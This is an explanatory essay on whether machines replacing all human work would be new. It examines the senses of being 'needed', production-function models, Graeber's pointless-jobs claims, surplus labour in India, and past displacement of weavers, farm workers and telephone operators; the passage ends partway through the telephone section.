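# Is human obsolescence new, and what would replacement by machines do to human agency?

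## The dispute, and what it means to be needed

Human obsolescence is the idea that machines could do all the work people are now paid to do, as well as people do it and at lower cost, so there would be no economic reason to employ people. Novelists and essayists wrote about the idea long before computers existed. Economists now study it too, and some model a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can do all economically valuable work. People disagree about whether such a world would break with the past and what its inhabitants would lose.

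Some people reply that there is little to lose, because the economy never depended on most people. On this view, a small number of farmers, engineers and inventors kept everyone fed and made everyone richer, while the rest did work the world could have done without. Ordinary people never steered history either. If so, machines that take over the work and the decisions would take away nothing that most people ever had. Opponents answer that losing every trade at once would be different from past losses, because a weaver or a clerk who lost one trade could look for another.

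The dispute involves two questions. The first is whether a past in which humans were supposedly unnecessary undercuts the worry about automation. The second is whether replacement by machines differs in kind from the displacement that earlier workers lived through. Answering one does not settle the other. Someone could accept that the economy of 1800 would have got by without most people's work and still think that general replacement would be new. Someone else could hold that human work has always been indispensable and expect AI only to end some jobs and make room for others, as the power loom did.

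The worry about human obsolescence is old. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler wrote in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" and that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, introduced his readers to the term "technological unemployment" for the unemployment that results when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it.

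Butler and Keynes feared different things, though. Butler feared that humans would lose their standing and live on, perhaps more comfortably than before, as the inferior race. Keynes thought that unemployment from machinery was "only a temporary phase of maladjustment", and he was more uneasy about what would follow. He expected living standards in the leading countries to be four to eight times as high within a century, and he imagined three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week to share out the little work that remained. Humanity would then lose its "traditional purpose", the struggle for subsistence, and Keynes dreaded the adjustment.

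Keynes's forecast was half right. Robert Skidelsky (2023), in *The Machine Age*, reckons that average real income per head in rich countries has risen about fivefold since 1930, as Keynes expected, but that the full-time working week has shrunk only from about 50 hours to 40. He thinks Keynes underrated how much people would go on wanting, treated work purely as a cost, and ignored who would get the gains and hence hold power. Herbert Simon was more plainly wrong when he predicted in 1960 that artificial intelligence would soon replace all human labour, a prediction Trammell and Korinek (2020) recall in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of economic models. Such failures are a reason to distrust predicted dates, but they don't show what would happen if machines did replace human labour.

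### Five senses of "needed"

When somebody claims that the economy needs people, or that it never did, the word "needed" can carry at least five meanings.

- Nobody can replace this individual. If a singer falls ill on the night, the concert does not go ahead, even in a city full of people who can sing. A supermarket with a sick cashier calls in another cashier.
- Nothing can replace people as a class. Any one bus driver can stay at home and the buses still run. If every driver stays at home the buses stop, unless the buses can drive themselves.
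- The work serves survival. The staff of a waterworks keep a town alive. A wedding photographer does not, however much the couple would mind if she failed to turn up.
- The work serves growth. Engineers who extend the power grid make it possible for a region to produce more next year. A barber who cuts the same number of heads each year does not hold the region back, and does not push it forward.
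- Someone powerful would lose by its withdrawal. When baggage handlers walk out in August, the airline loses money every hour, and its managers come to the table.

Much of the dispute comes from switching between these meanings. If the claim that workers were always replaceable is about individuals, it is true of nearly everyone who has held an ordinary job. But an employer could replace a dismissed weaver because other weavers were available, which doesn't show whether the mill could have run without any people. A machine that weaves changes the position of weavers as a class.

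Work can also be necessary for survival but not for growth. A family that lives off its own potato field depends on that work to survive, but the national economy could grow for decades without it. In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) defines a kind of work as inessential to growth if output can keep rising without limit while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price does not explode. His possible examples include hospitality, design, literature and the work of judges. Growth may not require ever more judging, but a country would still need courts. Fortune (2026) nevertheless summarised the argument as a claim that the bulk of today's jobs are not "important enough to bother replacing". That wording makes it easy to mistake a point about growth for a judgement of the work's worth.

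Work that keeps somebody alive doesn't always matter to somebody powerful, either. A woman who nurses her bedridden father may be keeping him alive, but no minister or shareholder would lose anything if she stopped, so her work gives her no hold over them. Nobody would die if a casino's staff stopped work, but a town that lives on gambling taxes would quickly feel the loss, and so would its mayor. Leverage is the power people have because others lose something if they withdraw their work, taxes, military service or consent. How much of it has ever come from being needed is a historical question.

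Butler's letter contains an early argument of this last type. He thought that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people to feed them, repair them and build their offspring, much as people depend on their livestock. But although farmers keep their sheep healthy because they depend on them, the sheep have no say in how the farm is run. Being needed gives people power only if they can withhold something and know that they can. Butler also wrote that the dependence would last only until machines could reproduce themselves. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces how his view darkened after that. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he described machines as something close to parasites, which thrive because people have an economic interest in improving them, and he feared that the human race would degenerate as a result.

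### Displacement, obsolescence and agency

Displacement happens when a machine takes over tasks that particular workers did, while other work remains for people. Much of economists' reasoning depends on that other work remaining. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to sketch the years from 2026 to 2030, in which AI automates a growing share of cognitive work and displaced workers have to search for jobs in other occupations. The search may be long and the new job worse, but searching makes sense only if other occupations exist. Keynes's technological unemployment is displacement that happens faster than people discover new uses for labour.

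Obsolescence applies to roles. A role is obsolete for humans when machines do it as well as people and more cheaply, so there is no economic reason to employ a person in it. The standard example is the "human computer", a person once employed to do arithmetic by hand for scientific and military research. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence*, points out that these people did not get worse at arithmetic. Digital machines raised the expected standard beyond what any human could reach, so there was no longer any reason to train new people in the skill.

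In this case, displacement and obsolescence occurred together. The role became obsolete, and the people who held it were displaced into whatever else they could find. Under general obsolescence, every role would be obsolete at the same time, so people would have no other role to move into, at least none that anyone had an economic reason to hire a person for.

Danaher defines obsolescence more widely, as the state of no longer being useful or used, measured against some goal. A person's abilities may decline through illness or age. Social needs may change, as when a priest becomes less useful because his church has lost influence. Or rivals may improve, as happened with the human computers. Danaher also distinguishes actual from perceived obsolescence, because employers sometimes wrongly assume that older workers can no longer do the job, and those workers can lose their jobs as a result.

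Danaher doubts that general obsolescence is a coherent idea under this wide definition. People keep inventing new purposes, so there is no fixed list for machines to take over. Some activities, such as chess and friendship, are also worth doing for their own sake. Machines have long played better chess than people, but people still hold tournaments, study openings and enjoy themselves. He makes an exception for rare cases, such as a person in a persistent vegetative state, but these have nothing to do with technology.

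The objection is a good one against anybody who thinks that machines could make human life pointless by outperforming it. It has less force against the economic version, which concerns reasons to employ people and leaves open whether people have reasons to do things. A professional chess player with a paying audience is an exception to general obsolescence in the economic sense, because the audience wants to watch a human being even if a machine plays better, but an amateur who plays on Sundays is not. So besides its assumption about machines, the economic version assumes that too few people would pay extra for work because a person did it. It is also compatible with Danaher's view in *Automation and Utopia*. He writes that "human obsolescence is imminent", meaning that human activity matters less and less to human well-being and to the fate of the planet, and he regards this as an opportunity.

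Losing an economic role matters partly because it may affect agency, both individual and collective. Individual agency is a person's ability to form aims, act on them and make a difference. A woman exercises it when she decides to open a bakery, borrows the money and sells bread to her neighbours. Collective agency is a population's ability to set, challenge and reverse what its institutions do. Voters exercise it when they remove a government, as do tenants when they force a city to abandon a demolition plan, even though no single voter or tenant decides the outcome.

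Individual and collective agency don't always occur together. Under a dictatorship, a carpenter may run his workshop as he likes but have no influence on the laws. In a working democracy, a prisoner can't choose when to eat, though his fellow citizens can change the government. Neither kind of agency is the same as being needed. Most pensioners have no employer, and many travel, raise grandchildren, run charities and vote in large numbers. But they are only limited evidence that agency would survive general obsolescence, because they live in societies where other people still work, pay taxes and could refuse to.

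### How much an economy would miss its workers

Economists have exact tools for part of this. A production function is a formula for how much an economy produces, Y, from its capital, K (such as machines and buildings), and its labour, L. The marginal product of labour is the extra output that one more worker adds. In a competitive market it sets the wage. The usual explanation, which Trammell and Korinek give, is that if a firm pays a worker less than he or she adds, another firm can gain by offering more. The labour share is the part of total income paid for work, and the rest goes to the owners of capital. An input is essential if output falls to zero without it, however much there is of everything else. Flour is essential to bread in this sense, but a bread machine is not, even though a large bakery would lose most of its output without machines.

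Suppose first that Y = K^0.4 × L^0.6, a formula economists call Cobb-Douglas. Labour is essential here, because if L is zero, Y is zero no matter how many machines are added. Labour also receives 60% of income at every level of K, since its share equals its exponent in this formula.

Now suppose that Y = (0.4√K + 0.6√L)². Labour is useful here but not essential, because without workers the machines still produce 0.16 × K. Let L = 1 stand for the whole workforce. At K = 1, before more machines are added, both economies produce 1, pay a wage of 0.6 and give labour 60% of income.

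| Machines (K) | Wage, first economy | Wage, second economy | Labour share, second economy | Output lost if all workers vanish, second economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 60% | 84% |
| 100 | 3.79 | 2.76 | 13% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 23.9 | 24.4 | 1.5% | 3% |

In the middle row, for example, K = 100, so the sum in the brackets is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 = 4.6, and total output is its square, 21.16. Without workers the sum is 4 and output is 16, which is 5.16, or 24%, less. The marginal product of labour is 0.6 × 4.6 = 2.76, which is 13% of 21.16.

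In the bottom row the two economies pay almost the same wage. But if all the workers left, the first economy would produce nothing, while the second would still produce 97% of its output. People can earn more, in this example about forty times more, even as output depends on them less. A wage measures what one more worker adds when all the others are there, not what would be lost if they all left together. Arguments that infer from high or low pay whether society needs its workers confuse these two quantities.

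"Miss them less" refers to proportions. The absolute amount lost when the workers vanish rises from 0.84 to about 48, because everything in the second economy has grown. Proportions probably matter more for power, and the same formula gives them for the owners of the machines. If the workers disappeared, the owners would lose 60% of their income when K is 1, 13% when K is 100, and only 1.5% when K is 10,000. Owners therefore have a reason to negotiate when K is 1 that they may not feel when K is 10,000.

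A partial withdrawal shows the same pattern. If half the workforce stops working, the first economy loses 34% of its output at any level of K. The second loses 32% when K is 1 and 0.9% when K is 10,000. The losses at K = 1 are so close that people could hardly tell from a strike today which of the two economies they were living in. Restrepo ends his paper with a similar thought experiment, in which the present economy would collapse if half of us stopped working, whereas in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

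### The assumption behind the numbers

The two economies differ in their elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily machines can stand in for people in production. According to the HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*, John Hicks introduced the concept in 1932 and Joan Robinson did so independently in 1933. If the cost of machines relative to workers falls by 1%, and firms respond by using 2% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because people don't buy more left shoes per right shoe when left shoes get cheaper. The elasticity is exactly 1 in the first economy above and 2 in the second, which is why the formula has square roots.

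Labour is essential when the elasticity is 1 or less, because output then requires some of both inputs. Above 1, output is possible without labour. The effect of additional machines on labour's share of income also changes direction at 1. Machines become cheaper as they become more plentiful, and if the elasticity is above 1, firms buy so many more that spending on machines takes a growing share of income. Below 1, that share shrinks. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same weights, the wage rises from 0.6 and levels off at about 1.67, and output levels off too. Labour ends up with more than 99% of income because workers are the scarce input that limits output, and extra machines add almost nothing.

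The shrinking loss in the table therefore comes from the assumed elasticity of 2, and estimates from past economies do not support a value that high. In *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), David Autor and B. N. Kausik use the same family of formulas and estimate the elasticity at 0.92 for the United States between 1954 and 2019 and at 0.72 for a pool of eleven other industrialised countries. They write that earlier studies report values between about 0.5 and 1.5. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) is more cautious, describing the question of whether the value exceeds 1 as "empirically contested" and adding that there may be no stable value to find.

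With an elasticity below 1, more machines per worker should have raised the labour share. In the United States it fell instead, from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, so something other than a growing stock of machines must have lowered it. Autor and Kausik assume that new processes and products changed the formula itself. On that assumption, they estimate that the falling share accounted for about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. So a smaller share and a higher wage can go together in real data as well as in a made-up economy. They add that if the share fell because firms gained market power, the fall would have lowered wages.

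The rising wage in the table is a separate result and rests on further assumptions. The example has one kind of capital, and more of it always makes each worker more productive. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models AI as a distinct kind of capital and finds that the labour share begins to fall once the elasticity passes 1, but the wage begins to fall only when it passes about 3. At an elasticity of 2, therefore, pay rises while the labour share shrinks. If machines substituted for people still more readily, with an elasticity above about 3, both would fall. In the later version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek (2023) find that under full automation the labour share falls on almost any assumptions, but wages may rise or fall, depending among other things on how much production relies on scarce natural resources.

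The example also assumes that the stock of machines stays the same after the workers vanish, but real machines break down. If only people can repair and rebuild them, the 97% of output that survives on the first day will not last long, so labour is still essential, though the full effect of losing it is delayed. Butler's remark about reproduction is relevant here because machines stop depending on people once they can maintain and replace themselves. The estimates from 1954 to 2019 cannot show how an economy with such machines would behave, because they measure how readily firms replaced workers with looms, lorries and computers that could do neither.

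## The claim that the economy never needed most people

People who say that the economy never needed most of us seldom argue from production functions. They argue from experience, and point to offices full of people whose absence nobody would notice, or to villages with more hands than the fields could use. Their argument has four steps:

1. Most people were already unnecessary to the economy.
2. No disaster followed, and most of those people got by.
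3. AI will make people unnecessary in the same way.
4. So there is nothing new to fear.

The conclusion follows only if "unnecessary" means the same thing in the first and third steps. The second step is that unnecessary people got by. If so, something must have kept them fed and housed, and the argument fails if AI would take that away.

Some people defend the first step by saying that modern work is inessential. Others say that societies have always had more people than they could use, and still others say that an employer can replace any individual.

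### Work that nobody would miss

In *Sam Altman on Zero-Person AI Companies, Sora, AGI Breakthroughs, and more*, Rowan Cheung (2025) interviewed Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at the company's developer conference in October 2025. Cheung said that a farmer fifty years ago would not have believed that the internet could create a billion desk jobs. He then asked whether Altman worried that AI might affect a billion knowledge workers before any new jobs appeared.

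Altman agreed. He said a farmer, who keeps people alive, would look at what he and Cheung do all day and conclude "that's not real work" and that they were "playing a game to fill your time". Altman said his own job feels real to him, and that people today might look down on the jobs of the future in the same way. He expected people to find plenty to do, though he had short-term worries about a fast transition and thought the social contract might change a lot.

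Some of the press coverage was harsher than the interview. Landymore, in *Sam Altman Says If Jobs Gets Wiped Out, Maybe They Weren't Even "Real Work"*, took Altman to be telling people to stop worrying about their jobs because the jobs were fake anyway. Shein (2025), in *Sam Altman: Jobs in the Intelligence Era Are 'Not Real Work'*, wrongly credited Altman with Cheung's remark that internet jobs came "out of nothing". Altman argued that each generation's idea of real work depends on what it has had to struggle for. He did not say that losing today's jobs would be harmless.

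Still, other people can use his farmer to support the first step of the argument, taking "needed" to mean needed for survival. Few modern jobs keep anyone alive directly, but the farmer of 1975 bought diesel, spare parts and cattle vaccine, and he probably had a bank loan. The small share of people who still farm in rich countries can feed everyone else only because many others, some of them at desks, supply them. So survival depends on more people than those who handle food.

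The farmer also leaves out pay. A web designer in 2025 may do nothing that keeps anyone else alive, but her clients pay her and she lives on that income. Altman predicts that people will find things to do, but that doesn't settle whether anyone would have an economic reason to pay them for it.

The anthropologist David Graeber made a stronger claim in a 2013 essay for the magazine *STRIKE!* and then in his 2018 book *Bullshit Jobs*. He argued that a great many jobs are so pointless that even the people who hold them can't justify them, although they have to pretend otherwise. His examples included lobbyists, corporate lawyers and public relations specialists. He contrasted them with nurses, cleaners and bus drivers, whose work matters and often pays badly. Graeber's standard is easier to meet than the farmer's, since a job meets it by answering a demand or otherwise improving people's lives,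 as a wedding photographer's does.

Nobody can measure social value directly, so Graeber proposed to accept workers' own judgment of their jobs, and he relied on polls. His essay prompted the best known of these, YouGov's *More than a third of British workers say their job is making no meaningful contribution* (2015), in which 37% of working British adults said their job made no meaningful contribution to the world, 50% said it did and 13% were unsure. The share fell to 33% when YouGov repeated the question with 5,889 workers for *Overall, one third of Britons say their job is not making a meaningful contribution* (2024).

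Graeber went further than the poll. He reasoned that if 37% of jobs are pointless, then 37% of the rest exist to support pointless jobs, as when somebody cleans a lobbyist's office. He put the total at slightly over half of all labour, though his figures add up to about 60%. Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2022), in *Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'*, reply that this breaks his own rule that workers are the judges of whether their jobs are pointless. If the cleaner thinks her job is pointless, she is already among the 37%, and if she doesn't, Graeber's rule doesn't allow him to overrule her.

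Soffia and colleagues also tested Graeber's claims on a much larger survey, the European Working Conditions Survey, in which interviewers visit workers at home. They counted a job as useless if the employee "rarely" or "never" felt they were doing useful work. In 2015, 4.8% of almost 30,000 employees in 28 countries gave one of those answers, down from 7.2% in 2005, whereas Graeber thought pointless jobs were multiplying.

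The pattern across occupations was also close to the reverse of what Graeber expected. Only 1.3% of legal, social and cultural professionals and 1.9% of business and administration professionals felt their work was useless. The figure was 8.1% among cleaners and helpers, 9.7% among refuse workers and others in elementary jobs, and highest, at 15.2%, among labourers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport. Graeber was right about nurses and teachers, very few of whom thought their work useless. The 2024 British poll fits his view a little better, because 53% of people in financial services said their job made no meaningful contribution, but so did 53% of people in retail. YouGov's *24% of American workers say that their job does not make a meaningful contribution* shows that people with higher incomes in the United States were more likely to find their work meaningful, which counts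 against his view that pointless jobs tend to be well paid.

The totals seem to differ mostly because the questions were worded differently. In 2015, 37% of British workers told YouGov that their job made no meaningful contribution "to the world". In an international survey the same year, which Soffia and colleagues cite, 10% of British workers disagreed that their job was useful to society. In the European survey, 5.6% of employees in Britain and Ireland rarely or never felt useful. The YouGov figure may be too high, because a hairdresser might well say that she contributes nothing to the world but that her customers are glad she is there. The European figure is probably too low, because anyone who felt useful "sometimes" counted as having a useful job. Even the highest of these figures is some way short of "most people".

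None of these questions measures what would happen if the work stopped. Building labourers report useless work more often than anyone else, yet there is demand for buildings. Soffia and colleagues suspect that people call their work useless when managers treat them badly or the job gives them no chance to use their abilities. They are tentative about this because a survey taken at one moment can't separate cause from effect. Their explanation fits a distinction in *What Makes Work Meaningful* between work that lets people develop their skills and work that improves other people's lives. A job can do one without the other.

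A job can also be useless to society but valuable to an employer. Suppose two rival firms hire lobbyists to pursue the same contract, and their efforts cancel out. The country would lose nothing if both lobbyists resigned, but if only one did, her employer would lose the contract. Graeber explained pointless jobs in a similar way, comparing modern finance to feudalism, in which rich people keep a retinue to maintain their power and prestige. On his account, people with pointless jobs have a place in the economy because somebody powerful wants them there. A machine that did their work more cheaply would make them unnecessary to their employers for the first time.

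Anyone who borrows Graeber's figures for the first step of the argument also has trouble with the second, because Graeber thought pointless work was harmful and called it "spiritual violence". The data partly support him. British workers who felt that their job was not useful scored 49.3 on average on a standard index of wellbeing, against 64.5 for the others, although unhappy people may also be more inclined to think their work useless. Still, these workers were paid, as is everyone whose work Restrepo would class as inessential to growth. They got by on their wages, which general obsolescence would end.

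### More people than the work required

Another defence of the first step starts from people who had no work, or whose work added nothing. In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx argued that capitalism keeps producing more workers than employers want at any given moment, as machines displace some and others arrive from the countryside in search of wages. He called these surplus workers the industrial reserve army.

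Marx thought the reserve army was useful to employers because it gave them people to hire when trade picked up and kept wages down in the meantime. If a town's mills have places for 100 weavers and 120 live there, a weaver who asks for more money knows that twenty others would take his place. If only 90 live there, the mill owners have to bid against each other for workers, as landlords did after plague killed a large part of the workforce in the fourteenth century. The twenty weavers without work therefore benefit the owners, who would have to pay more if the twenty emigrated.

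These weavers are needed in the sense that their disappearance would hurt somebody powerful. They gain little from this, because they have no work to withhold and can put pressure on the owners only by leaving town or refusing to undercut those with jobs. But Marx's account is a poor precedent for AI. Employers benefit from a reserve army because it disciplines the workers they would otherwise depend on. If a machine weaves as well as a person and costs less, its price limits what any weaver can ask, and the owner no longer gains from having unemployed weavers nearby.

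In 1954, the economist Arthur Lewis described people who worked but whose work made no difference to total output. A family of ten, for example, might live on a small rice farm that yields 100 sacks a year. Seven people could do all the work, but ten share it because there is no other work nearby. If three of them leave for the city, the other seven work longer days and the farm still yields 100 sacks. The marginal product of each of the ten is therefore zero, but they all eat because the family divides the harvest, giving each person ten sacks.

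Lewis built a theory of development on this. Johnston (1961) explains in *The Role of Agriculture in Economic Development* that Lewis assumed the countryside had so much spare labour that modern industry could draw on it as if the supply were unlimited. The number of people industry hired then depended only on how many it wanted. Lewis estimated the spare labour at about 25% of labour, according to Ben Olken's lecture slides, *Labor Markets* (2021).

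The claim has a strong form and a weaker one that are easily confused. Basu, in *A Theory of Surplus Labour*, defines surplus labour as workers whose removal would not reduce total output. Johnston's description of crowded countries makes only the weaker claim that many rural workers add less than they need to live on. A man who adds six sacks to the harvest and eats ten consumes more than he produces, but the harvest would fall by six sacks if he left, so he isn't surplus by Basu's definition. Bhagwati and Chakravarty (1969), in *Contributions to Indian Economic Analysis*, list four definitions from the literature and show that a worker can be surplus under one definition but not another.

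### What the influenza in India showed

The American economist Theodore Schultz doubted that anyone was surplus in the strong sense, and he published a test of the idea in 1964. The influenza of 1918–19 killed about 6% of India's population and, according to Olken, reduced the workforce by about 8%. If a quarter of farm labour had been surplus, the survivors should have been able to farm as much land as before.

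Schultz compared 1919–20 with 1916–17, a pre-epidemic year with similar weather. He had no direct figures for output, so he used the area farmers had sown and checked whether the provinces with the most deaths also had the largest falls in sown area. From other studies he took a figure of 0.4 for the effect of labour, meaning that 10% fewer workers would produce about 4% less. That implied a fall of 3.3% across British India. The actual fall was 3.8%, according to Schultz's table, reproduced in Olken's *Labor Lecture 1* (2008). Bhagwati and Chakravarty report that Schultz's own estimate of the labour effect, from ten provinces, was 0.349. He concluded that there was no surplus labour.

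Amartya Sen disputed this in *Surplus labour in India* (1967). By Bhagwati and Chakravarty's account, Sen added three provinces Schultz had left out and corrected errors in the size of the workforce. After these changes, the estimate no longer matched the other studies Schultz had used as support.

Another objection to the design was that influenza kills indiscriminately, whereas Lewis was thinking of people who leave farms that have more workers than they need. A village might have ten families of five, each with enough land to occupy four people. If influenza kills one person in each of five families, all the land is still sown. If it kills all five members of one family, their land lies idle until somebody takes it over. Either way, the village has 45 people left to do the work of 40, but the sown area falls only in the second case. A fall in the sown area could therefore mean that land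 was slow to change hands, not that labour was scarce.

Bhagwati and Chakravarty reject this objection, but they don't side with Schultz either. They think output could fall no matter who died. In their example, some families share their harvest while larger farms hire workers for wages. When people die, each survivor's share of the family harvest grows, so the survivors will take paid work only for a higher wage. The larger farms then hire fewer people and grow less, so output falls even though the economy as a whole had labour to spare. They also cite Shakuntala Mehra, who separated the year's two harvests and found no significant decline in the first one after the epidemic. Almost all of the fall was in the later harvest, which varies a lot with the season anyway. Many survivors may also still have been weak.

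Schultz's result is therefore weak evidence against a surplus of a quarter across India, and it can't rule out smaller surpluses in particular places. Another researcher, whose work Bhagwati and Chakravarty describe, counted workers and tasks in the Indian state of Bihar in 1957–58. Even after allowing for the busiest weeks, he found a surplus of 8.6% of the labour force in the north of the state and 19.8% in the south. Those figures depend on a judgement about how many hours a day a farm worker could reasonably work, which technical facts can't settle.

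The busy weeks matter because people can be idle for months and still be needed. Olken's earlier slides quote a 1990 study that put rural unemployment at 39% for men and 50% for women in the slack season, and at 12% and 11% at the peak. Most of the women who were unemployed in the slack months would have been working at harvest time.

Even if Lewis was entirely right, a quarter of the workforce is not most people, and those workers are surplus only while the others stay. Olken notes two ways in which the last workers on a farm could add nothing. Either the farm uses land and labour in fixed proportions, or the people who remain are willing to work more hours at the same wage. In both cases, people still harvest the rice. An economy can have a great many workers with a marginal product of zero and still produce nothing if all the workers leave, so Lewis's theory doesn't support the idea that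 the economy could do without human labour altogether.

Surplus people did not flourish. The weavers at the mill gate were poor, and the rice family lived close to subsistence. "No disaster followed" may be a fair summary for the society as a whole, but it understates these people's hardship.

### Replaceable one at a time

An employer can replace almost any worker, and this is the remaining defence of the first step. But as with the dismissed weaver, that does not mean the economy can do without all of them.

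The rice farm is a simple example of the mistake. If any one of the ten family members left, the family would still harvest all 100 sacks, so the ten individual losses add up to zero. But if all ten left, the family would lose all 100 sacks.

The same happens, less starkly, in an ordinary economy. In the Cobb-Douglas economy with labour's exponent at 0.6 and 1,000 workers, output falls by about 0.06% if one worker leaves. A thousand losses of that size add up to 60%, which is labour's share of income. But if all 1,000 workers leave, output falls by 100%.

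It also matters whether a worker is replaced by a person or a machine. When a nurse loses her job to another person, other hospitals still need nurses, and nurses can still bargain together. But if she loses it to a machine, other hospitals can buy the same machine instead of hiring her.

### Keeping to one meaning

No single meaning of "unnecessary" makes both the first and the third steps true. If it means "not vital to survival", the first step is true of many jobs, but AGI would take over far more than those. If it means "adding nothing at the margin", the first step may be true of some farm workers in some seasons, but nobody has shown it for most people anywhere. If it means "individually replaceable", the first step is true of almost everyone, but the third is false, because AGI would replace people as a class. If it means "replaceable as a class", which is what AGI would make people,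 the first step is false, because until now nearly everything would have stopped if everyone had stopped working.

The failure of this argument removes one reason not to worry, but it doesn't prove that machines will ever replace people as a class, or that the result would be bad if they did.

The rice family is the one precedent in this material that defenders of the argument could use. Its three spare members added nothing to the harvest, yet they ate as well as the others. So people can live without being economically needed, provided that those who control the harvest share it. The family shared because the three were relatives and the other seven were there to do the work. To apply this precedent to a world with AGI, defenders would also have to assume that the owners of the machines would feed people who are neither related nor useful to them. That could turn out to be true, but the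 history of surplus people does not establish it.

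## How displaced workers, and horses, fared in the past

Unlike the spare workers on the rice farm, who never had enough to do, displaced workers had a paying trade until a machine took it over. Economists have argued for two centuries about what happens to such people, and one of the most famous economists in that debate changed his mind.

### Ricardo on machinery

The English economist and MP David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, according to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* He took this back two years later in a new chapter for the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

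Ricardo originally thought that machines only moved people from one job to another. If a new machine let the same workers make four times as many stockings, and customers wanted only twice as many, some stocking makers would lose their jobs. But their employer would still have the money that used to pay them, and he would use it to hire people to make something else. Ricardo later came to think he had overlooked that an employer's profit can stay the same while his total output, which wages come out of, shrinks.

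In his example, an employer has £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 for a year's wages. His workers produce goods worth £15,000, which covers the next year's wages and leaves him a profit of £2,000. One year he sets half of them to build a machine, and ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. After he takes his usual £2,000 from the goods, £5,500 is left for wages, enough to employ about 42% of his workers. With the machine's help, they produce goods worth £7,500 a year, which again covers their wages and his profit. The employer is as well off as before, but output has halved and more than half of his workers have lost their jobs.

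The example assumes that employers pay wages out of goods they already hold, which few economists would now accept as a general rule. It also assumes that the machine arrives all at once. Ricardo conceded that real inventions come gradually, and he expected cheaper goods to let the rich save more, until their savings employed as many people as before. He didn't want the state to discourage machinery, because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home. He argued that capital kept at home would always employ somebody, since "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men". He had concluded that workers were right to think machines often harmed them, but he did not predict permanent mass unemployment.

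### Spinners and weavers

The cotton trade gave Ricardo's contemporaries evidence for both of his views. Machines developed in the 1770s spun yarn faster and more cheaply than people using spinning wheels at home, who lost their trade. But somebody had to weave the cheap yarn into cloth, and no machine could yet do that well, so many of the spinners became weavers and went on working at home. Britain held no census until 1801, so nobody knows exactly how many made the change.

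The power loom came about a generation later. One loom could produce more cloth than ten or twenty hand weavers, and it was too big for a cottage. The factories needed few people to run the looms, so this time most of the displaced workers had no similar work to go to. Knowable Magazine reports that the average weekly pay of handloom weavers in the English cotton industry fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, while factory workers earned about 120 pence throughout.

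Power looms probably did not cause all of this fall. In two Lancashire towns, weaving families' earnings halved in the five years from 1814, and the war with France ended in 1815. Ricardo pointed out in the same chapter that peace lowers wages, because the people the war employed have to compete for other work. Prices also fell after the war, so weavers' purchasing power fell less than their earnings. Even so, their trade never recovered, and cotton weaving by hand almost disappeared over the following decades.

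British workers in general did better than the weavers, but for a long time they gained little from the new machines. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. He named this lag "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory workers in the 1840s. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen argued that the new industries had needed more capital than Britain had, which kept profits high until investment caught up. Ricardo had similarly expected savings to restore the demand for labour in the end.

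Historians disagree about the size of the lag, partly because they measure the cost of living differently. If Allen is roughly right, a boy who started work in 1780 could have spent his whole working life in the pause, and his grandchildren would have received the higher wages.

### Leaving the farm

The decline of farm work displaced many more people than the power loom did. According to Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), 25% to 30% of American workers farmed in the early 1930s, but only 2% or 3% did in 1982.

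The economist Wassily Leontief used an Iowa farm to argue that such a change need not hurt. In the 1930s, he wrote, a farmer and his family worked 75 or 80 hours a week with a team of horses, and nearly all of their income was in effect a wage for that work. By 1982 the family had machines and worked far fewer hours. Its wage income was perhaps no higher than before, but it earned far more from its capital. Leontief called the transition "smooth and practically painless", because the same people received both the wages and the income from capital.

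The mechanization of American farming was smooth for the families who stayed, but Conversable Economist points out that about nine in ten of their neighbours left farming altogether. A hired hand who lost his place to a tractor received none of its earnings and needed a job in town. Most such people eventually found one, since American unemployment did not rise as people left the land. The change also took fifty years, so much of it could happen as farmers' children chose other work.

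### The telephone operators

The history of telephone operators shows what one machine did to the people it replaced more clearly than the history of farm work, because farm work declined slowly and for many reasons. In 1920, telephone operator was among the most common jobs for young women in the United States, and operators' main employer, AT&T, was the country's largest employer. Operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Dial telephones and automatic switches let callers connect calls themselves. AT&T and its subsidiaries introduced dial service city by city, and by 1940 it covered more than half of the network.

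In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used the fact that cities switched to dial telephone service at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not switch until 1939. The economists compared 2,846 American cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940, and followed both women who were operators at the time and young women who reached working age afterwards.

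After a switch to automatic exchanges, the number of telephone operators aged 16 to 25 fell at once by 50% to 80%. This removed about 2% of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women. The effect on their prospects was larger, because operators seldom stayed long and the exchanges were always hiring. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the job might have given 10% to 15% of these women their start in work.

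Yet young women in later years were just as likely to have jobs as before. More of them worked as typists and secretaries, who earned about as much as operators, and more worked in restaurants, often for less. Wages in these cities don't seem to have fallen much either, although pay records are limited.

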